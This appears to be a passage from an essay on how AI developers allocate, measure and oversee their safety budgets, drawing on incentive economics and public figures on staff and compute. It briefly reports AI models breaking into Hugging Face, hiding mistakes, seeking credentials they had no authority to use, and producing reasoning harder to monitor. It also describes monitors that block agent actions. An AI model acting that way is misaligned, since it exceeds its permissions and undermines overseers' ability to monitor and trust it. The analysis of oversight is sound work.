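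Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers. The two economists show that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus in such cases, even when the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus for it.

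A manager of safety work can count tests run, papers published and jailbreaks found (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). It is much harder to measure whether a fix will hold against an attack nobody has tried, or whether an alignment method will still work on a more capable model. The multitask model therefore predicts too much effort on work that can be counted, such as finding jailbreaks, and too little on the rest. Shah and Farquhar describe a similar trade-off within evaluation, writing that projects that test a model's alignment are usually either important or tractable "but not both". Automated audits are easy to run, but it is unclear whether they matter for the worst risks. A test that could catch a model hiding its intentions would be very important, but it seems close to impossible to build.

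Anthropic's roadmap may contain an example. In October 2026 the company retired its alignment goal in its existing form while it considers which goals work best for alignment. The remaining dated goals covered security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy. Anthropic hopes that publishing goals will be a "forcing function" that gets many departments to cooperate, so alignment now lacks a push that the other areas have. This isn't evidence that alignment lost staff, since work can continue without a published goal. In May Anthropic chose not to replace a completed goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would push that work along.

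Teams also spend time arguing for resources instead of doing safety work. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts named the resulting losses "influence costs" in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). These losses can arise even when executives are honest and competent. Staff waste hours on lobbying and on making themselves look good, and executives make worse decisions because staff have slanted or withheld information. Measures against lobbying, such as cutting off communication, cause further losses.

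Milgrom and Roberts argue that a promise to ignore lobbying usually isn't credible. A head of safety might announce in January that the division of resources is final until July. If the red team reports a serious jailbreak in March and asks for chips, the head would be irresponsible not to listen, and everyone knows this in January. Every team therefore has a reason to prepare an alarming case for March.

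The head of safety also depends on the same teams for information. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which has to rely on the armed forces to tell it what they need. Congress can't separate real worries about national security from career interests and rivalry between the services. The head of safety has the same problem when an interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, reports that it is close to a breakthrough. The team may be right, but hardly anyone outside it is qualified to judge.

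There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, though it isn't specifically about the safety teams. A person familiar with the company's research told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". A former senior employee said that people working on other ideas felt like second-class citizens. Both sources were anonymous, and researchers whose projects lose out tend to blame politics. Lobbying can also be useful, because a team that has to defend its request may notice that many of the proposed experiments aren't worth running.

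Release dates push companies to put resources into safety work that they must finish before launch. If nobody has tested a model for cyberattacks by its release date, the company must delay the launch or look reckless, whereas an alignment project can lose a month without visible consequences. In the model of finding and fixing, suppose that a company takes one of its 10 units for research that might make every unit of fixing twice as effective next year. It splits the other nine evenly, so this year's share of harm prevented falls from 0.40 to 0.35. If the research works, next year's share rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Counting only those two years, and assuming that the same amount of harm is at stake in each, the research is worth doing if its chance of success is at least one in three. But an executive whose job is to release this year's model safely considers only this year's drop in harm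 prevented.

More work on current models isn't always a sign of this pressure. Google DeepMind's safety team used to avoid Gemini's everyday safety priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. It has since built up a group that works closely with the Gemini teams to get alignment methods into the product. Shah and Farquhar argue that today's models now resemble the ones that could soon speed up AI research, so progress on them should carry over. They also want to be ready in case powerful systems arrive soon. These are good reasons, but a team under pressure to be more useful to the product would give the same ones, and outsiders can't tell how much the reasons or any such pressure influenced the change.

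### What developers reveal about the actual division

Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor Shah and Farquhar's summary states how many people, chips or dollars go to each kind of safety work. The two companies mostly publish the names of teams and changes in their priorities. The total for all safety work is also uncertain. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives only a rough estimate of safety staffing across the companies.

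Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a page in an outside directory of safety research, lists separate groups at the laboratory for risk assessment, mitigations, loss of control, interpretability and several other subjects, but it doesn't give their sizes. Counting the people in these groups would still miss much of the safety work, because Shah and Farquhar report that work under the Frontier Safety Framework has spread from their own team to a huge number of other teams across Google.

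Anthropic gave a rare headcount in 2025, when it introduced a Safeguards Research Team and named its leader and nine members. The ten were to work on resistance to jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring. This work included both finding and fixing problems, so the headcount can't be divided between the two. The team also works with a larger safeguards organisation that builds and runs the protections.

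Job advertisements also combine safety work with its evaluation. In June 2026 Google DeepMind advertised a senior post designing the training that makes Gemini safe and building the tests that show whether the training works. The salary was $262,000 to $365,000, with a target bonus of 25%, or roughly $65,000 to $91,000. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, it matters what the bonus would depend on. If it depended on the holder's own tests, the company would be paying someone to choose tests that the training passes. A month later, in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) sought staff for every area of their team's work and did not ask for a particular type of person, so their advertisement doesn't show where the team thought it was short of staff.

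Publication counts are easy to get, but they don't show how a developer divides its safety budget. In early May 2026, Anthropic's research pages listed 51 posts by its alignment team, 38 by the Frontier Red Team, 35 on interpretability and 25 on the effects of AI on society. This doesn't mean that alignment gets a third of the budget and red-teaming a quarter, because a post can take a week or a year, and a security engineer may publish nothing. At Google DeepMind, most of the safety team's work on mitigations is unpublished, and so is its recent work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. Counting publications would therefore make the company look as if it mostly found problems and seldom fixed them.

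Changes of direction are better evidence, because they show what a team gave up. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The researchers tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. They now measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problem they care about. That probably makes it easier to abandon a failing method, but it also gives them something to optimise other than safety, which is the danger in the multitask model.

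### A single head, competing bids or a reserve

The simplest arrangement is to let a single head of safety divide the budget. The head can see both the work of finding problems and the work of fixing them, and can move people between the two without negotiating. But a head who decides that interpretability research is hopeless can end it, even if that judgment is wrong. Every team will lobby the head, and the head's boss can too.

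With competing bids, each team proposes what it would do with a given amount, and a panel or an executive chooses. Bids reveal information that only the teams have. To help apply the equal-benefit rule, teams should state what they would add with 10% more and drop with 10% less, because a general case for the importance of red-teaming doesn't show how much the last red-teamer contributes. Bidding also favours work that is impressive to demonstrate, such as a jailbreak that takes five minutes to show to a panel, over work such as a theory of how to align future models, which may have nothing to show for years.

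Companies can limit the lobbying by leaving fewer decisions open to it. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that an efficient organisation restricts its managers' discretion, above all over decisions that matter a lot to the staff affected and little to the organisation. Moving from a 5–5 split to a 6–4 split is such a decision, because it hardly changes the harm prevented in the model, but a team that stands to lose a fifth of its budget will fight hard to keep it. A company would do well to settle small differences by a fixed formula once a year and reopen the division only when it looks badly lopsided. In related work, Milgrom and Roberts find that an efficient organisation first changes who takes part in decisions and what criteria it uses, and turns to financial rewards only as a last resort.

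Formulas have drawbacks too. Milgrom and Roberts point to universities in which each school must fund itself from its own income. This stops schools from taking from each other's budgets, but it also makes it hard to move money to where it would do the most good. Among safety teams, this could leave a red team with idle chips while a safeguards team has none.

A reserve keeps some of this flexibility. The company sets aside chips and staff time and releases them when a risk reaches a threshold chosen in advance, for example when tests show that a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Because the threshold is already agreed, nobody has to argue for the resources when the company is busiest. Until then, the chips can run jobs that the company can stop at short notice.

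The benefit of a reserve depends on how it is spent. Suppose a company has spent 6 units on finding problems and 2 on fixing them, holds 2 in reserve, and is preventing 23% of the harm. If reaching the threshold releases the reserve for fixing, that share rises to 38%, but if the red team gets the reserve for more tests, it rises only to 26%. The red team will probably be the first to ask for the reserve, since it has just made the discovery.

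Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have thresholds for strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its strongest protections to more uses if its models could help expert-backed groups cause a catastrophe worse than COVID-19, and Google's framework calls for stronger mitigations as dangerous capabilities grow. But Anthropic's roadmap and Shah and Farquhar's summary don't mention any staff or chips reserved for when a model reaches a threshold, so the teams might have to request them as other teams do.

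A reserve that is released when a risk reaches a set threshold doesn't help with hazards for which nobody wrote a threshold. Even where a threshold exists, someone has to declare that the risk has reached it, and an executive who stood to lose chips could delay that by asking for another test. Long-term research never triggers a threshold, so it is better off with a separate team and a fixed budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and attach strong rewards only to the first job. On this basis, a company could set targets for its red team but not for its alignment researchers.

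## Measuring what is spent and what it achieves

Setting a target for a red team, or checking whether safety work as a whole gets enough resources, requires measuring that work. Outsiders have counted people and publications, and two companies have published figures on compute. The headlines about each of these figures were somewhat misleading, mostly because of what the figure leaves out or what total it refers to.

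### Counting people

For a Bloomberg column published in March 2026, Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. The companies declined to answer, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

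Glass.ai tried to count generously. It looked for safety staff behind vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included safety fellows on temporary contracts and even people who take part in bug bounties. Olson still expected the count to miss some relevant staff. The search relied on what people write about their jobs on LinkedIn, and security engineers have good reasons to share very little there.

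Three companies objected that the count was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since a count like this will always understate safety staff at a company that spreads them across product teams, but Anthropic could have used its payroll records to settle the matter.

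The total of 11,000 employees is as doubtful as the count of safety staff, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and, at Google DeepMind, scientists who work on subjects like protein folding. If Glass.ai missed half the safety staff and only half of the 11,000 work on frontier models, the share would be nearly 14%, four times the original figure. The count is decent evidence that safety staff are a minority at these companies, but it is too rough to rank the companies.

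### Counting publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke tried to estimate how much of the companies' published research is about safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety work if its safety probability rounded to one, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

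The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap, and the method counts every publication equally.

Commenters on Finke's post found more serious problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's alignment posts appear only on a separate website, which the program had not searched. If Anthropic has moved more of its safety writing there over the years, the missing posts could explain some or all of the decline. Finke accepted the point and said a second version seemed necessary.

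Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which inflates safety's share of published research at every company. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which lowers safety's share there. The same reader thought that no public data could answer the question, because the answer depends on how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and little of that work is published. That seems right. Finke did introduce the post as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what one would like to know.

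### OpenAI's 20%

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced the monitoring system it had built after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and adds that this varies a lot between workloads. The 20% is therefore relative to the compute used to run the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total compute or its training compute.

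Press reports were less precise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described an extra 20% burden on "aspects of training". Constantin's text explains that the system adds about 20% to the cost of what it covers, but the headline mentions only a 20% compute overhead. The figure also happens to match the 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023 for aligning superintelligence, so a hurried reader could think the overhead fulfils that pledge.

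How much of OpenAI's total compute this monitoring uses depends on how much inference it covers. In August OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Monitoring would add about 2% to the company's total compute if covered inference made up 10% of that total, and 10% if it made up half. OpenAI has not published the share of its compute that goes to covered inference.

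A rise in this figure would not necessarily be good news either. The system starts with low-compute detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more compute. If a model misbehaves more often, or the detectors raise more false alarms, the investigators run more often and spending rises. A company could therefore report higher spending on monitoring because its newest model behaved worse than the last one.

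Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of staff, engineering and research delays. OpenAI described the cost of its new security measures as "great" but gave no figure.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

A month later Anthropic published its own figures, which several news organisations misdescribed. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", and Scripps News reported the same.

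Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) gives a different account. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the numbers come from one sample week, 13 to 20 July. In Soni's account, the figures are shares of different totals, not the ends of a range, and they cover safety work in general.

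Reuters' version is almost certainly right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements: how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Monitoring belongs to the second and the percentages to the third, so a reporter could easily have combined them.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. But Anthropic decides which work fits that description, and nobody outside the company had checked how it classified the work. The company plans to let embedded evaluators verify such figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), it also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because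 some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

One week is a short sample, because safety's share of research compute can change a lot without any change in safety work. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for a large training run. If it postpones the run and temporarily uses those 40 units to serve customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although the safety teams get no more compute. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pre-training could raise its next published figure in the same way.

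OpenAI's 20% is the cost of monitoring divided by the inference monitored, while Anthropic's 6% is safety work divided by research compute. A company could have a high figure on one measure and a low one on the other, so these percentages can't show which company spends more on safety.

### How definitions change the answer

Suppose a company uses 2% of its compute for safety research, 1% for evaluation, 9% for monitoring and 4% for security. Its safety share is 3% if only research and evaluation count, 12% if monitoring is included, and 16% if security is included as well. All three figures are accurate, but a company under criticism will prefer to report 16%.

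The choice of total matters as much. If 40 of the 100 units serve customers and the company reports its safety budget as a share of the other 60, the three figures rise to 5%, 20% and 27%. The same company can truthfully report a safety share as low as 3% or as high as 27%.

A broad definition can also hide a cut. If the company halves its safety research to 1 unit and raises monitoring to 11 because it is running more AI agents, its safety share including monitoring rises from 12% to 13%. Someone who saw only that figure would think safety was doing slightly better, even though the researchers who work on future models had lost half their chips.

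Safety's share of "research compute" is hard to interpret unless the developer explains what the term covers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that less than a tenth of it went on the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If a company with the same spending put 6% of its research compute into safety, that would be $300 million. It could make that amount sound far better by reporting, truthfully, that it spent more than 60% as much on safety as on the final training runs for its released models.

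Denain and Wu add that a share of spending differs from a share of computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle between jobs, while a final training run keeps them busy. Two teams with equal budgets may therefore get different amounts of computation, so anyone comparing a safety team with a training team needs to know whether the figure measures spending or computation.

Outsiders have slightly more information about AI developers' total spending than about their safety spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI estimates the computing power that five developers use, which differs from what they own because some rent most of it. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held in July 2026, 6% of research compute would be about 3.6% of all compute, excluding any safeguards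 that run on customers' requests. The two figures are from different years, so this gives only a rough idea of the scale. Accounts published for stock market listings would provide more reliable figures, and Denain and Wu expect more of them when OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. But Epoch AI's breakdown of MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts has no separate line for safety.

Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish a breakdown of all their compute every two weeks. In their invented example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse, and 4% to research that does little for capabilities. A further 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. Safety therefore gets at most 4% of compute, or 8% if the classifiers are counted. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects picked at random from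 outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be picked, so that readers could judge whether the labels made sense.

Their sorting rule is stricter than Anthropic's. It counts any compute that improves capabilities at all as capabilities compute, even if that compute does more for safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain this strictness in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that would still slow AI progress if companies reframed their work to avoid it, so they would rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

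That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it is less suitable for measuring a safety budget. Much alignment research also makes models more useful, so a strict rule would exclude it from the safety total. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. A small team studying how to control future models may use hardly any chips, so its work would barely count.

Accuracy is another difficulty. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut capabilities research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if the error amounts to six percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the entire safety research budget in their example.

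### Activity and results

Even a carefully defined safety share shows only what a company put into safety. Anthropic has also published figures on what its monitoring does. Mint reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform, and that a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated checks. People looked at about 50 of the most urgent cases.

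These impressive volumes measure only activity. If the monitor blocked half as many actions next month, the agents might be behaving better or the monitor might be missing more. To tell which, Anthropic would need to find out how many harmful actions got through, for example by planting some and counting how many the monitor stopped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of its offline monitoring. Figures from such evaluations are a better guide to what the money buys than a count of flags.

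A safeguard can have gaps in coverage even when the company has paid for it. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A safety budget would have shown the cost of building the filters, and perhaps of running them, but not this gap. It became public because Anthropic described it in its risk report.

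Small staff surveys are easy to overinterpret, even though employees presumably know whether they have what they need. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, and METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and how coarse the questions were. A survey asking safety researchers whether they had enough compute would have the same problems, and its respondents would have an interest in the answer.

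### Indicators for a reviewer

No single number is enough, so a reviewer should collect several that are hard to distort all at once. The table lists eight, and a developer could produce most of them from records it already keeps or could easily start keeping.

| Kind | Indicator | What it would show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Safety share of staff, compute or money | How much safety gets next to everything else | Relabel product or security work as safety, or choose a smaller total |
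| Input | Planned against actual resources | Whether managers took resources back during the year | Plan low, or hand over idle chips in the last week of the quarter |
| Process | Share of requests granted | Whether teams get what they ask for | Grant small requests and refuse large ones, or discourage teams from asking |
| Process | Delay between request and decision | Whether help comes in time | Start the clock late, or reply quickly with a token grant |
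| Process | Evaluations cut short | Whether release dates limit testing | Plan shorter tests from the beginning |
| Result | Serious findings fixed on time | Whether finding a problem leads to a repair | Downgrade findings, extend deadlines or look less hard |
| Result | Incidents that earlier tests missed | How good the tests were | Monitor less, or define "incident" narrowly |
| Independence | Who can overrule a cut, and how often they have | Whether anyone outside management can protect the budget | Give the power to a committee that never hears about cuts |

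The comparison between planned and actual use is probably the most informative of the inputs, because it doesn't depend much on how a company defines safety, as long as the definition stays the same throughout the year. If the plan gave the alignment team 1,000 chips and the team used 600 on average, the reviewer can ask who took the other 400 and why. There may be a good reason, such as the team abandoning an experiment.

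The share of a safety team's compute requests that the company grants can be misleading. Suppose the team makes nine requests for 100 chip-hours each and one for 10,000. If the company grants the nine and refuses the tenth, it has approved 90% of the requests but about 8% of the compute. A reviewer should therefore ask for both figures. A high approval rate may also mean that the team has learnt to ask only for what it will get, which a reviewer is more likely to discover by talking to staff than from any record.

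The share of findings fixed on time can mislead in a similar way. A company that finds 10 serious problems and fixes them all on time scores 100%, while one that finds 40 and fixes 30 on time scores 75%, despite fixing three times as many. If bonuses depended on this indicator, the easiest way to improve it would be to find fewer problems, as the multitask argument predicts. Counting incidents that earlier tests missed is a useful check, because a company that stopped looking for problems would sooner or later have more of these incidents.

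That check works only if somebody notices the incidents. Scripps News reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported cases from the previous six months in which its models behaved in "unexpected or concerning" ways, including hiding mistakes and seeking credentials they had no authority to use. OpenAI also announced a framework for reporting such cases in future. The number of cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the company was watching and how closely, so it would be unfair to rank OpenAI below a competitor that had disclosed none.

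The last indicator is less numerical than the others. Many companies could name a committee with the power to reverse a cut, so the reviewer should ask when the committee last reversed one, or at least considered it. If it has done neither, then either management has made no bad cuts or the committee doesn't see them.

### What the public scorecards record

The best-known outside scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, independent reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

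None of the six areas is specifically about staff, compute or money. Evidence on resources can at most contribute to a broader grade, so readers can't infer a developer's safety budget from its grades. The index grades openness separately from preparation. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but only a D+ for existential safety, which was still the joint highest grade in that area. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but this doesn't show that its safety budget shrank.

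The index is better suited to tracking promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. A company that weakens a commitment may well cut its safety budget later, but it can also spend more.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which lists compute among the subjects with major gaps. Because the index rewards disclosure, a company that reported a tiny safety budget would deserve more points than one that spent generously but didn't disclose it. The scores are therefore mainly evidence of how little information reviewers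 have. Without a reliable figure for total compute, nobody outside a company can calculate the share that goes to safety.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap works differently because the company sets the goals itself. It contains no budget, but its dates come close to a public comparison of planned and actual progress. For instance, when the moonshot security projects fell behind schedule, readers could see by how much and why, which is more than most developers offer.

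The roadmap has the weaknesses of any self-set target. Anthropic can choose goals it expects to reach, change them or withdraw them, as it did with its alignment goal in October. Readers also can't tell from a missed date whether the project lacked staff, proved harder than expected or was set aside for something better. If Anthropic published the planned and actual staff and compute beside each goal, readers could begin to tell these causes apart.

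### A third of the research budget

Some researchers would require minimum spending instead of doing most of this measuring. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The figure remains well known partly because Bengio and Hinton are among the most cited researchers in AI.

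The gap between the proposal and current practice looks very large. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, whereas the proposal covers budgets and includes ethical use. Still, to get from 6% to a third with the same total, a company would have to multiply its safety research by five and a half and cut everything else by almost 30%. Without those cuts, it would have to multiply its safety research by nearly eight.

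A fixed share has advantages. Nobody can calculate the ideal amount of safety work, so a crude rule may do better than an executive's guess, especially when the executive has a product to launch. A fixed share also grows with the company, unlike a promise based on the compute it had in 2023, and it gives the head of safety a rule to cite when another team wants the same chips. If every developer had to follow the rule, none would fall behind the others by complying.

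The most obvious objection is that companies would relabel existing work as safety. The invented company above could raise its reported share from 3% to 27%, most of the way to a third, without reallocating any chips or doing any new work. A stricter definition would make this harder, but it would also exclude useful safety research that happens to improve a product.

The right share probably also differs between developers. Suppose testing a powerful model properly costs $50 million in compute, whoever built it. That would be 1% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but 35% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu report for MiniMax over a year. OpenAI could meet its obligations with tests that used very little of its budget, while MiniMax would exceed the minimum before doing any alignment research. A fixed share also penalises efficiency, because a company that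 halved the cost of its red-teaming by automating it would have to find something else to spend the savings on.

Safety teams might not be able to use the money well. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and eight times as many chips would not produce eight times as many ideas. A company that had to meet its quota by December might rerun the same evaluations, which is useful only up to a point. This is a better argument for raising the minimum over several years than for having no minimum.

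IFP, a think-tank in Washington, proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift resources away from that research, for instance towards running models for users and developing applications. This avoids demanding the same share of resources from a developer of modest systems and one whose models can improve themselves. But moving chips from research to customers would not by itself give a safety team more resources, and the scheme would do as little for long-term research as a reserve tied to thresholds.

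A more workable minimum would cover only a narrow category, such as alignment research and dangerous-capability testing. It would exclude monitoring and security, which companies already have commercial reasons to pay for. The company would state the minimum in staff and chip-hours, as OpenAI should have done with its pledge, and raise it on a schedule as total compute grows. The percentage would look much less impressive than a third, but it would be much harder to reach by relabeling other work as safety.

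## Why developers have a conflict of interest in reviewing their own safety spending

Even a narrow minimum needs someone to judge whether the company has met it and whether it is high enough. At present, the company itself usually makes that judgment, and its interests differ from the public's. If a safety test finds a hazard, the developer may have to delay the release. It bears the whole cost of the delay, but much of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people. Even executives who are honest and care about safety can have this conflict.

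### When looking for hazards pays

Let H be the expected harm if the company releases a model with a particular hazard, and s the share of that harm the developer would bear itself, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. Let m be the chance that it fixes a hazard it has found, as in the earlier model of finding and fixing, and D the cost of delaying the release. If a test finds the hazard, the developer saves s × m × H on average and loses D. Ignoring the cost of testing, it gains from looking only if

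s × m × H > D.

If H = $100 billion, s = 0.1, m = 0.6 and D = $8 billion, the developer would save $6 billion and lose $8 billion by finding the hazard, so it is $2 billion better off not knowing. Society would avoid $60 billion of harm. Even if customers lost another $8 billion by waiting for the model, finding the hazard would be worth $44 billion to everyone combined.

The chance that the model has the hazard doesn't affect the condition, because a test causes delay only if it finds something. If the test had a one in ten chance of finding the hazard, the developer's expected saving would be $0.6 billion and its expected loss $0.8 billion. False alarms would make testing even less attractive, since they cause delay without preventing harm.

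A company could lose by learning about a hazard because a finding is hard to ignore. Once a red team has written down a serious jailbreak, colleagues will ask what was done about it, and a court may one day read the memo. The vice-president in the invented case found it much easier to cut the test to four days than to overrule a finding. For the same reason, a rule that requires companies to act on the hazards they find, but not to look for them, could lead them to look less.

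The result depends on the numbers. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would gain from looking if s were above 13.3%, m were above 80% or the delay cost less than $6 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $8 billion is about six weeks of revenue. A real six-week delay would probably cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the existing models, but it could cost more if they moved to a rival for good. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue.

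The worst disasters also have the smallest s. An expected harm of $100 billion could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. A company can't lose more than it is worth. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, its expected loss would be at most $2 billion, or 2% of the expected harm. Executives also have a personal stake, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. But an executive who expects a rival to release a similar model anyway may think that delay would do little to prevent the catastrophe.

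### Four conflicts inside the company

Inside a developer there are at least four separate conflicts, and fixing one can leave the others as they were.

Executives who set both release dates and safety budgets have the most direct conflict of interest. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic described safety work as resource-intensive, said it must divide limited funds among computing power, talent and safety, and called the returns on its safety investments unclear. An executive choosing between safety work with unclear returns and a launch with a date and a revenue forecast will be tempted to favor the launch.

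Executives can also change the standard they have to meet. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the promise covered, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The same company therefore made the promise, revised it and decided that it had complied, though the change may well have been sensible and came too early to look like a response to this launch.

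The second conflict affects safety staff, whose pay and shares depend on the company. If a red-teamer owns shares worth $3 million, reporting a finding that lowers the company's value by 2% would cost her $60,000. Few findings move a valuation that much, so a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues probably matters more to most people. Shares also give her a reason to prevent disasters that would hurt the company, but at best they lead her to weigh harm as other shareholders do, with the same small s.

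A third conflict arises when the people under review choose the reviewer. An executive can get a lenient review without asking for one by choosing, from several qualified candidates, someone who already sincerely believes the risks are modest. Developers that choose and pay their outside evaluators create a similar problem.

Finally, published safety results are useful information, but they are also marketing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the share of misaligned outcomes on an internal test of computer use had fallen from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which is unlikely to help sales. But the company chose the tests and decided what to publish, so readers can't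 tell how typical either result is.

Warnings about AI's dangers can also help a developer's business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he also sees a commercial interest in restricting cheaper rivals. A writer at the website The State of AI thinks that talk of doom has helped Anthropic, but doubts the theory that a safety researcher staged his resignation to help the company's share sale. A developer may therefore gain from presenting AI in general as dangerous and its own models as safe, and a safety budget that is large, or looks large, supports both claims.

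### What drug studies show

Medicine has much better data than AI on whether a company's money affects what studies find. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

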